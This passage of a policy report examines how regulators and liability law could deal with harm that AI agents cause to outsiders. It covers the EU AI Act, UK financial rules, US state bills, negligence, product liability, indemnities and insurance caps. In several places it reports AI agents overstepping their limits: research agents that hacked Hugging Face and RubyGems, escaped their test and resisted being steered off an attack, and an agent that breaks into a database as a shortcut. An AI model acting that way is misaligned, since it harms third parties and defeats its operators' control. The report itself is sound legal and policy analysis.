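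The Code of Practice gives labs similar freedom. It lists safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them, but lets each lab choose what is "suitable and necessary". *Regulating AI Agents* counted 24 model providers that had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; Meta refused to sign. The paper also reports concerns that several large US providers had privileged access late in the drafting.

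Some discretion is hard to avoid, because lawmakers who fixed a required accuracy level or a list of safeguards in 2024 would have been guessing about software that hardly existed. *Regulating AI Agents* accepts that flexible rules may adapt better. But the regulator then needs staff who know enough to challenge a lab's claim that its safeguards are "appropriate".

### Rules that assume a knowledgeable user

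Reed and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They examined UK rules for online platforms and financial services, data protection law and the AI Act, and found that in each case regulators assume that a firm can assess the technology it buys, that people make the decisions, and that the firm can explain a failure afterwards. All three assumptions are doubtful when a bank uses an agent that runs on another company's model.

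Reed and colleagues first propose bringing suppliers into regulation, and one way is through contracts. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires financial firms to ensure that their IT outsourcing suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and allow access to data and premises. Those suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist making similar promises, because nobody can predict when an agent will do something unwanted.

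The UK can also regulate suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system. The supplier then has to assess itself every year, test how it would cope with emergencies and submit to annual reviews. Reed and colleagues expect the main AI labs to become candidates once finance depends on their models. Designation would help if a lab's service failed and dozens of banks' agents stopped working. It would do less for one bank whose agent misreads customers' instructions, because the regime is meant to prevent disruption across the whole system.

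They also propose a way to judge an agent's decisions when the law requires reasonable care. A judge can imagine being in an employee's position but not in an agent's, so the researchers suggest that, until better measures exist, an agent should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. Although they reject the comparison between agents and employees, here they compare only the results, not how a firm should supervise the work.

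The standard needs an adjustment for volume, because a regulator that looked only at error rates would treat a clerk and an agent with the same rate as equally safe. Suppose each gets 1 percent of refunds wrong, but the clerk handles 100 a day and the agent handles 10,000. The agent makes 100 mistakes a day to the clerk's one. Its mistakes may also have a common cause, such as a misread returns policy, and so all fall on the same group of customers.

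Reed and colleagues also want regulators to monitor systems while they operate, with live access to logs and possibly the power to suspend an agent. People couldn't do this at the speed of an agent, so an FCA review recommended that the regulator develop its own supervisory AI agents. These could detect patterns that no single firm can see, such as many firms' trading agents making the same move at once because they run on similar models. But METR used AI agents to read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack and described them as often unreliable, so a regulator would need people to check any alarm before shutting down a bank's agent.

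### The case for keeping the user responsible

Regulators can still hold the firm that uses the agent responsible. Reed and colleagues themselves say that it must remain primarily responsible, because it controls the setting in which the agent acts. The retailer, for example, could have kept a clerk in charge of refunds.

Under existing data protection law, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is responsible for the processing, and choosing an agent is part of deciding how. After an automated system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud, the Dutch tax authority argued that no official had personally decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, reasoning that responsibility comes with the decision to deploy a system and use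 its output.

If the defence had succeeded, the organisations that understood their systems least would have been the safest from regulators. Keeping the user responsible also gives the regulator one known company to question first. This can improve suppliers' behaviour too, as the special terms for financial firms show. Those firms would have had less reason to ask for disclosure and access if the regulator had held only their suppliers responsible.

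That last argument depends on bargaining power. A large bank can refuse to sign until a supplier agrees to share information, but a small retailer usually has to accept standard terms or do without the product. It is therefore reasonable to hold the retailer responsible for limits it can set itself, such as refund caps and permissions, and to require the lab and the vendor by law to disclose known weaknesses.

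Data protection and UK financial rules require particular outcomes, so in theory the reason for a failure doesn't matter. But Reed and colleagues observe that regulators also publish guidance and are often lenient with firms that followed it. In practice, the standard falls between reasonable care and an absolute duty, so a responsible user is unlikely to face a severe penalty for one unforeseeable mistake.

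Microsoft, which supplies AI and also sells services built on other companies' models, funded the research by Reed and colleagues. The funding is not a strong reason to distrust their main proposal, because the proposal would put more duties on suppliers, whereas a supplier like Microsoft might prefer a theory that divides responsibility more widely.

### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI likewise keeps the organisations that deploy agents accountable for them, so the public and officials know which organisation to approach. But a deployer that accepts accountability for a weakness in the model it uses may still have no means of finding that weakness.

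US states have concentrated on the developers of the most capable "frontier" models. *Regulating AI Agents* contrasts the AI Act with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The state laws base their heavier duties on characteristics of the developer, including its size, rather than the product's purpose. A large lab therefore can't avoid those duties by describing its agent's purpose narrowly, but a small company with a very capable agent may fall outside them. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

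California's law is also clearer than the EU's about what happens inside a lab. Pistillo quotes its requirement that large frontier developers assess and manage "catastrophic risk" from the internal use of their models, which covers models they never release. However, "catastrophic" is a high threshold, so this requirement would do little for website owners affected by smaller incidents. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, for example, reached only aggregate statistics, and the false tip in Philadelphia was marked as spam.

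Illinois's SB 315, another state law on frontier developers, deals with audits. An audit could correct the main weakness of self-assessment if the auditor can see what the company would rather keep private. OpenAI has agreed to admit outside assessors, but they work under limits negotiated with the company. A legal right to see records would be more useful, especially records of tests the lab decided to continue after an alarm.

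At federal level, the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that signed it and then ignored it would face no penalty under the accord itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against firms that deceive consumers, so it could pursue a lab that advertised safeguards it didn't have. The FTC has opened an inquiry into AI companies, but that doesn't establish that any of them broke the law. Consumer law is also poorly suited to protecting outsiders such as RubyGems, which had bought nothing from the lab whose agents attacked it.

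### What regulators must do themselves

Before any of these duties can help an outsider, regulators have to define compliance, find out about failures, inspect companies and reach those abroad. The EU's delayed standards show how the first task can hold up the rest, since national authorities can't enforce high-risk duties that lawmakers have postponed until 2027 or 2028.

Incident reports take regulators the least effort to obtain, but they can arrive only after the company has noticed the incident. OpenAI discovered three of its four June incidents in August or September, so even a duty to report within days of discovery would have left the authorities unaware of those three until at least August. For a high-risk system, the AI Act's duty to report also begins only once the provider has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. *Regulating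 AI Agents* warns that this link is hard to establish for agents, because the model, the tools and the settings may each have contributed. The system provider must investigate a serious incident, but the Act doesn't specifically require it to report its findings.

Regulators therefore also need information from others. The Act protects whistleblowers and lets members of the public complain to national authorities. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about the lab. But a complaint is most useful when the victim knows whom to complain about, and RubyGems did not know for four months. Individuals cannot sue under the Act, so whether they can recover their losses depends on other law.

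European authorities have strong powers of inspection on paper. They can demand documents and data, visit premises unannounced and, under certain conditions, examine source code. They can order a company to withdraw a system and, in some cases, ask other firms to cut off access to it. But several companies under different supervisors may hold the evidence about one agent. In the refund example, the national authority would question the retailer and the AI Office would question the lab, and neither would see the danger of hidden instructions unless they compared answers. *Regulating AI Agents* suggests pooling the information that companies already supply, perhaps in the AI Office. That would be a modest and useful reform, although most of this information dates from before a product goes on sale and would not cover what an agent does afterwards.

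The AI Office is also short of staff. It reportedly had 125 employees in late 2025, just short of its target of 140, and only some of them work on enforcing the Act. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 working on the Act overall. *Regulating AI Agents* compares the Office with METR, which employs 30 people mainly to evaluate the risks of agents. The comparison is imperfect because the Office can require labs to supply evidence and doesn't have to run every test itself. But it still needs people who can recognise a weak test. It pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while the leading AI companies pay $241,000 to $422,000 for such roles in Europe.

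OpenAI's review of its own records costs more than $500,000 a day. Four weeks of that costs as much as a year's salaries for all 125 people at the AI Office, which would total about $13.6 million if each earned $109,000. An inspector with a legal right to all 50 petabytes of records would still have to rely on the company, or on software, to decide which to read.

Jurisdiction limits even a well-staffed regulator. The European Commission can fine a company, but it must rely on national authorities for any physical coercion on their territory, and many leading labs are based in the United States. Reed and colleagues warn that a supplier's home government may object when another country tries to regulate it, and that a lab could face contradictory demands if every country did so. They think these problems matter less in finance, where regulators already coordinate worldwide, than in online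 content, where national rules differ sharply.

A regulator can also lack authority over part of a problem within its own country. When Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, investigated illegal AI-generated images on the social network X, it could examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk that users would encounter them there. It could not investigate the creation of such images by the standalone Grok service, because the law it enforces covers services on which users encounter content from other users. An agent can generate content on one company's service, store it on another and publish it on a third. A regulator responsible only for the third would see the published content but could not inspect how it was generated.

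## Who pays when an agent harms an outsider

If a regulator fines a company over its agent, the money normally goes to the government, not the victim. The owner of the small website that the retailer's agent overloaded has to recover her losses through liability law. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that the United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. She would therefore have to rely on rules that courts and legislatures made for employees, products and hackers, which differ in what she must prove and which companies she can sue.

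### Agency and contract rules

Under agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, an employer usually has to pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because the law reserves that role for persons. Dickinson Wright explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The retailer therefore can't argue that its agent was acting for its own purposes instead of doing its job, as an employer sometimes can about an employee.

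Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that courts will borrow from agency law anyway. The retailer would then be liable for an action if it had given the agent permission, if its conduct had led others to reasonably believe the agent had permission, or if it knowingly kept the benefits of an unauthorised action.

These ideas mainly help people who make deals with an agent. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an "electronic agent" can make a binding contract even if no human reviewed it. A supplier could probably hold the retailer to an order that its purchasing agent placed. The outcome is less clear when the agent misjudges what its user wanted. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected.

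The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was effectively a separate entity, responsible for its own answer. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation (Blog of the APA, 2025). Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach similar results. The tribunal's reasoning would also prevent the retailer from blaming its agent as a separate entity. But it doesn't give the website's owner a claim, because Moffatt was a customer who had relied on the chatbot's answer, and she never relied on anything the retailer's agent told her.

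*Mobley v. Workday* could extend liability to vendors. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. A federal court in California allowed a rejected applicant's discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday (the company, not its software) was the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, and it depends on employment laws that cover an employer's agents. The website's owner has no similar law to use against the retailer's vendor.

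### Negligence

Negligence is the most flexible route because the claimant can sue the lab, the vendor or the retailer without having dealt with any of them. According to Aaron Rieke, a former US Federal Trade Commission official quoted by Keith (2026) in *Panel*, she must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused her an injury the law recognises.

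If the retailer had removed a speed limit from its agent a week before the overload, that would be good evidence of a failure that caused the harm. The outsider would find it harder to show that the lab was careless, because she would need to know how it tested the model and what a careful lab would have done differently. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that negligence is hard to prove while norms for AI safety are still developing. He also thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Published guidance may help courts decide what is reasonable. The national cyber agencies recommend limiting how much an agent can do in a given time, so a retailer with no such limit would have to explain why.

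Courts in the United States and England are generally reluctant to compensate a stranger for purely financial loss, meaning loss that involves no injury or property damage. If the overload cost the owner a day's sales but didn't damage anything, she might lose her case even with excellent evidence of carelessness.

In the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's hospital example, the trust could be liable even if it was not careless, but this appears to depend on the special duty a hospital owes its patients. The retailer has no such relationship with the owner of an unfamiliar website, so in England the owner would normally have to prove that the retailer was careless. The Taskforce's statement is not legally binding, although English courts have relied on its earlier work on cryptoassets.

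Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI largely fits traditional tort law, which governs compensation for civil wrongs. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he thinks AI creates distinctive problems only in complex systems and those that benefit third parties, and he recommends targeted changes. He is persuasive about the basic rules, but an agent that combines a lab's model, a vendor's platform and a retailer's settings is surely a complex system, so his exception could cover many of the cases that matter here.

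### Product liability and the new EU directive

In a product liability claim, the claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed her. She can sue the maker, and often the seller, without having bought anything. A retailer that only uses an agent doesn't sell it, so the possible defendants are the lab and the vendor.

US courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. Mukherjee and Chang note in *Operational Agency* (2026) that the standard summary of product liability law refers to tangible property. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring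 Liability Claims*).

It is also harder to decide who pays when agents recruit other agents. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, points out that the rules for component makers assume somebody chose the components in advance. If one company's agent brings in two other companies' agents during a task, a court would have to decide whether the first company had "assembled" a product from parts it never selected.

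Product liability also fits a lab's internal tests badly, because it generally applies to companies that supply products commercially. OpenAI had not sold anyone the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. At the Senate hearing prompted by the attack, Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same rule as any corporation that makes a faulty product (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). His comparison works well for an agent that a customer has bought but poorly for this attack.

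In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and claimants do not have to prove carelessness. Because companies hold the records, the directive also makes it easier for outsiders to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

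The directive covers a narrow range of harm, though. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or loss of data. It excludes any data used professionally and property used only professionally. A person could claim if a defective agent deleted their family photographs, but RubyGems could not claim, and neither could the website's owner for lost sales. The directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A lab has a defence if it never put the model on the market, so the directive, like US law, probably wouldn't cover an attack by an unreleased research model.

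### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Some activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for the resulting harm even if they were careful. Blasting with explosives is the usual example. An outsider would have to prove that running the agent was such an activity and that the danger it posed caused her harm. A lab that tests hacking agents without their usual filters is a much better candidate for this rule than a retailer that automates refunds.

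Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. Courts also consider whether reasonable care could have made the activity safe. If OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack by isolating its test properly, that supports a negligence claim but weakens the case for strict liability.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* recommends that US law adopt strict liability, which would remove the need to prove negligence, and loosen its tight limits on punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. The paper argues that the prospect of paying compensation doesn't give a company enough reason to prevent a catastrophe, because the company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover. Courts could strengthen that incentive by awarding punitive damages in smaller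 cases that revealed the same danger. The Institute for Law & AI says state courts could make this change themselves. To set the amount, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and the institute acknowledges doubts about whether that is practical.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard compare AI systems to animals, whose owners have long had special liability. They sort systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. A low-risk chatbot with a clear owner is a "Pomeranian", and a system that helps prioritise emergency patients is a "pit bull". An open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed is a "fox". A "wolf" is dangerous and has no accountable owner. Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as a version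 of the wolf scenario, which seems wrong because OpenAI owned the agents, ran their computers and could switch them off. They were closer to pit bulls whose owner had failed to contain them properly.

### Computer-access law and the problem of intent

A company whose systems an agent has entered would most obviously sue under laws against hacking. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A victim who has lost at least $5,000 can sue under it without showing physical damage. States have similar laws.

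The obstacle is the word "intentionally". A criminal who directs an agent to break into a company clearly intends the break-in, but if a lab gives an agent a difficult task and the agent hacks a stranger as a shortcut, possibly no person intended the break-in. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators that existing law is difficult to apply when a computer crime lacks human intent, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

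Evidence of what a company knew may help a victim's case. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests after finding agents in control of the package service, so a victim could argue that the company knew its agents might get out. Resuming the tests is good evidence of carelessness, and perhaps of recklessness, but it does not show that the company intended a break-in.

Some lawyers want courts to infer intent from the agent's conduct. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a proposal by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who point out that the law already attributes intent to corporations, which have no minds. They suggest looking at five factors:

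- how far the agent departed from what a person had directed
- whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- how well anyone can explain its behaviour
- how risky the setting was and how vulnerable the people in it were

Mythos 5 was hard to steer away from an attack once it had begun, so it would score highly on persistence. But a high score would only show that the agent acted as if it had a purpose. A court would still need a reason to attribute that purpose to one company instead of another. Gervais and Nay's candidates include developers, deployers, integrators and users.

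Mukherjee and Chang make a similar proposal. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it creates other agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer didn't choose the method. Mukherjee and Chang would use the agent's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety design as a stand-in for care. A causal graph would then link these features to the people who made the relevant choices. Safety design is probably the most useful evidence of the three, because it reflects a company's decisions. It also brings the case close to ordinary negligence.

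Criminal cases need more caution. Participants in Keith's panel warned against attributing criminal intent to a developer just because its agent did something unlawful. It would be unfair to imprison an engineer for an intention that nobody had.

### What California's AB 316 changes

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the website's owner sued in California, neither the retailer nor the lab could avoid liability by arguing that no human chose to send thousands of requests.

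She would still have to prove her claim, including any duty, carelessness and causation it required. The retailer could argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another company was partly or wholly to blame. It could say, for example, that it had set a reasonable speed limit and that a fault in the vendor's platform disabled the limit. The retailer would then be blaming the vendor's work rather than the agent's autonomy.

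Srinivasan warns that the law also doesn't settle who pays when three companies' agents interact and cause harm. Even if no company can blame the AI in general, each may still argue that another company's AI did the damage. A claimant would need records of the exchanges between the agents to answer that argument, and most such systems don't keep them. Srinivasan therefore wants lawmakers to require ways of tracing these exchanges, which would help outsiders more than removing another defence.

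### The suits against OpenAI and the Hawley-Murphy bill

In one of the lawsuits against OpenAI, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued under California's computer-access law and Unfair Competition Law. It argues that OpenAI can't avoid the consequences of unsafe actions by blaming an AI. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI is fighting the suit and points to its published technical report, its slower development and its decision to hold back a model that didn't meet its safety standards. Those steps may persuade a judge that no order is needed to prevent future harm, but they don't answer a claim about past break-ins. Private claimants under these laws generally need to have suffered a loss themselves, which is a difficulty for LASST.

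Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. As of 9 November 2026, he was seeking a temporary injunction. Among other things, Florida wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved, from advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable, and from offering it to minors in the state. The case relies on consumer protection law, so it mainly concerns OpenAI's users. An injunction might make future break-ins less likely, but it wouldn't compensate RubyGems or Hugging Face.

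Congress may address the problem of intent directly. On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to companies that build or run agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block violations.

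For a lab, this would largely shift the dispute from what it intended to whether its safeguards were reasonable. A lab that has tested its agent's hacking ability could hardly deny knowing that the agent can hack.

It is less clear when enterprises would be liable, because descriptions of the bill differ. According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply to operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. In 葉's account, the operator must know that its agent will recklessly cause the damage. Hawley wrote in an op-ed, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". If the retailer knew it was running a refund agent but did not know the agent could break into a website, it might be liable under MeriTalk's description but not under 葉's. Under Hawley's, liability would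 depend on whether the retailer had deployed the agent recklessly.

The bill also faces political opposition. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

### What it costs to make only one party liable

Who pays for harm affects how much of it occurs. Suppose one customer's agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing an outsider $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $200,000 a year. The lab can halve that chance for $2,000 a year per customer. The enterprise can also halve it, with tighter permissions and monitoring that cost $40,000 a year.

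| Measures taken | Yearly chance of harm | Expected harm | Cost of measures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Lab's only | 1% | $100,000 | $2,000 | $102,000 |
| Enterprise's only | 1% | $100,000 | $40,000 | $140,000 |
| Both | 0.5% | $50,000 | $42,000 | $92,000 |

Both measures are worth taking. Even after the lab has acted, the enterprise's $40,000 prevents $50,000 of expected harm.

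If the law made only the lab liable, the enterprise would save money by skipping its measure, and the total cost would be $10,000 a year higher than necessary. If only the enterprise were liable, the lab would have no direct reason to spend its $2,000, and the total would be $48,000 a year higher than necessary. Across 1,000 similar customers, the extra cost would be $10 million a year in the first case and $48 million in the second. Contracts could change this result, for instance if the enterprise paid the lab to act.

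Making both parties liable doesn't solve the problem if a court splits the damages equally. Once the lab has acted, the enterprise's measure prevents $50,000 of expected harm, but the enterprise would save only $25,000, which is less than the measure costs. The enterprise would have to bear at least 80 percent of the damages for the measure to pay for itself, while the lab needs to bear only 4 percent, and a judge is unlikely to know these figures.

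Under a negligence rule, by contrast, a party that skipped a worthwhile measure can be liable for all the damages. If only the enterprise were careless, it would save $40,000 but face $100,000 in expected damages, so it would take the measure. But the court has to work out which measures were worthwhile, and if both parties took them, neither pays for the harm that still occurs, leaving outsiders to bear the remaining $50,000 a year. Strict liability would compensate them, but it would make a company pay even if it had been careful.

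Liability also has much less effect on a company that can't pay the damages. If the retailer had only $1 million in assets and no insurance, its own expected loss would be $10,000 a year once the lab's measure was in place, however much harm its agent might cause others. It would not spend $40,000 to reduce that loss to $5,000.

### Who should pay

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, would start by tracing the human choices behind the harm. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, his 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* divides an AI system's life into five layers: its objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and the care people take after release. At each layer, a court would ask whose decision was involved, whether it caused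 foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility.

In the case of the overloaded website, this method would separate a lab's decision to reward speed in training from the retailer's decision to remove a speed limit. It also covers later conduct, such as whether the vendor ignored complaints from other websites. Hilbert does not claim that his method can produce exact percentages of fault, so it is more modest than the responsibility tensor.

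The website's owner might have to investigate five layers of decisions at several companies before anyone paid her. Hilbert recognises this and proposes a presumption that, when foreseeable harm occurs, would require companies to show they had taken adequate care. He also points to Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, under which one party can be liable for the full cost if nobody can divide the harm. These remedies would help the owner more than the map of layers would. She could recover the full amount from whichever liable company she found, and the companies could use the map to divide the cost among themselves.

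Others want developers in particular to carry more liability. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, "especially for AI model developers". The invented example partly supports this, because a lab may be able to reduce the risk for thousands of customers at little cost to each. An outsider may also find it easier to identify and collect from a large lab than from a small enterprise, provided she can show that the lab's model was involved.

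The best objection to relying on liability is that the threat of lawsuits can discourage labs from investigating and disclosing new risks, as Ramakrishnan warns in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Enterprises have a similar reason not to monitor their agents closely, but discouraging labs could do more harm because society depends heavily on them to find new risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after harm occurs is not enough and that governments or neutral experts should check in advance that developers are investigating properly. Strict liability might weaken the objection, since ignorance would no longer be a defence, but a lab might still prefer not to publish its findings.

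Another view is that the enterprise should pay because it chose to use the agent. Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that legal duties should follow from an organisation's decision to let an agent act without prior human review. This gives both the outsider and regulators one company to pursue, and it encourages enterprises to limit what their agents can do.

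*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a theory about how independent parties cooperate. Its "Downstream Principle" holds that the party receiving something is responsible for accepting it. The model only offers text, so whoever owns the agent is responsible for acting on that text. The principle can also make the victim partly responsible, because Burgess writes that the tools an agent contacts are downstream of its requests and responsible for allowing access. Hugging Face would then share responsibility because its systems accepted credentials that the agents had found. Burgess does expect the agent to clean up any mess involving third parties, but the Downstream Principle alone does not justify that.

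The more general objection to making the operator pay, which also applies to Singapore's framework, is that the enterprise may have had no way to find a weakness in the model. The example also shows that under this approach the cheapest precaution may not be taken.

The proposal *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would avoid part of this difficulty by making whoever runs the model liable, even for an open-weight model that someone else trained. However, it refers to both running and deploying a model, and different companies may do each. When the retailer's agent uses a lab's hosted model, the lab runs the model and the retailer deploys it.

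At the other extreme, a lab could compare itself with a laptop manufacturer, which doesn't pay when a customer uses its laptop to rob a bank. Mukherjee and Chang note that a developer may invoke a related principle from US copyright law, which protects sellers of general-purpose tools that have substantial lawful uses. The comparison is fairly good when a criminal deliberately directs an agent, especially one that runs on an open-weight model the lab can no longer see or stop. Keith's panel likewise thought that liability is harder to establish when a user directs the wrongdoing.

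The comparison with a laptop works much less well when the agent chooses the harmful action. A laptop carries out its owner's commands, whereas a lab's training affects which actions an agent will try when its user has asked for something harmless. A lab that hosts the model also runs it at every step of the task, but a manufacturer does not run the laptops it has sold. If the retailer asks an agent to check delivery addresses and the agent breaks into a courier's database to find them, the lab had some influence over that choice. The lab should still have to answer whether it took reasonable care, even if it calls its model a general-purpose tool.

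## How contracts and insurance move the cost

A company that has to pay an outsider will usually try to pass the cost to someone else. A contract between the retailer, its vendor and the lab can shift the loss among them, but it doesn't bind the outsider, who never agreed to it. She can still sue any of them if she has legal grounds, and the lab can't defeat her claim by pointing to a clause in which the retailer accepted all the risk.

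### One payment, from the outsider to the insurer

Suppose the retailer's agent corrupts the database of an address-lookup website while checking delivery addresses, and a court orders the retailer to pay the website's owner $600,000.

The retailer first checks whether its vendor gave it an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. AI suppliers' indemnities often cover only intellectual-property claims, such as a claim that the model's output copied somebody's work. Such an indemnity would pay nothing for a corrupted database.

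The retailer might still show that the vendor broke their contract, perhaps because a speed limit described in the product's documentation did not work. But many vendors cap what they will pay at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Under such a cap, a retailer that paid $60,000 in that period can recover at most $60,000, however much damage the fault caused.

The retailer then turns to its insurer. Suppose the policy has a deductible of $100,000, the part of a loss the retailer must bear itself. Whether the policy covers harm from AI makes a large difference to how much the retailer pays.

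| Who bears the $600,000 | If the policy covers the claim | If the policy excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, up to its cap | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Insurer | $440,000 | $0 |
| Retailer | $100,000 | $540,000 |

An insurer that has paid a claim can often pursue the vendor in the retailer's place. It normally gets only the rights the retailer had, so the $60,000 cap also limits what the insurer can recover.

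The website's owner could sue the lab instead. If the retailer had built the agent directly on the lab's model and promised to indemnify the lab, the lab could claim the $600,000 from the retailer. A court might refuse to enforce that promise where the lab's own carelessness caused the harm, unless the contract clearly covered such carelessness. If the retailer had gone bankrupt, the promise would be worth little and the lab would bear the loss.

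### What OpenAI promises its customers

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions that "dots and related agentic features" take on their behalf. Customers must set clear instructions and appropriate limits, and review what the agents do. They are also responsible for any purchases, and must promptly raise errors with their bank or payment provider.

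The bank may not accept the loss either. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens hold customers liable for what AI agents do with their accounts. A customer whose agent overpaid a supplier could therefore have no promise of a refund from either OpenAI or the bank.

OpenAI does indemnify business customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, unless the customer ignored or disabled relevant safety features or combined the output with another company's products. The second exception is a problem for agents because their purpose is to connect a model to other software. Read literally, it could remove the indemnity whenever the refund agent passes the model's output to another company's payment system. The indemnity also excludes beta services, so a retailer that tries a new agent feature early doesn't have this protection.

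The cap is in a separate contract, OpenAI's Services Agreement. The May 2025 version limited each side's total liability to what the customer had paid in the twelve months before the event giving rise to the liability. OpenAI has since replaced that version, but ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a partly machine-written record from a service that tracks companies' terms, indicates that the agreement dated 1 January 2026 keeps the cap and the intellectual-property indemnity.

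The cap in the 2025 version applied to both sides, but it did not limit their indemnities, which differed. OpenAI covered intellectual-property claims, while the customer covered any third-party claim related to the applications it had built on OpenAI's models, which would include a claim over the corrupted database. The retailer could therefore owe OpenAI the full $600,000 if the website's owner sued OpenAI, but could recover only $60,000 if she sued the retailer. The cap also did not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a retailer with good evidence of either could claim more.

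OpenAI's liability cap is much lower for shops that send it their product listings. Its *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* limits the company's total liability to $1,000.

### The "solely responsible" clause

In November 2026 Dickinson Wright reported that one of the biggest AI builders had updated its Commercial Terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The wording and timing match Meta's Commercial Terms, which were due to take effect on 30 October. *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, in National Law Review, quotes the clause, under which customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" associated with Meta's AI features and the resulting content.

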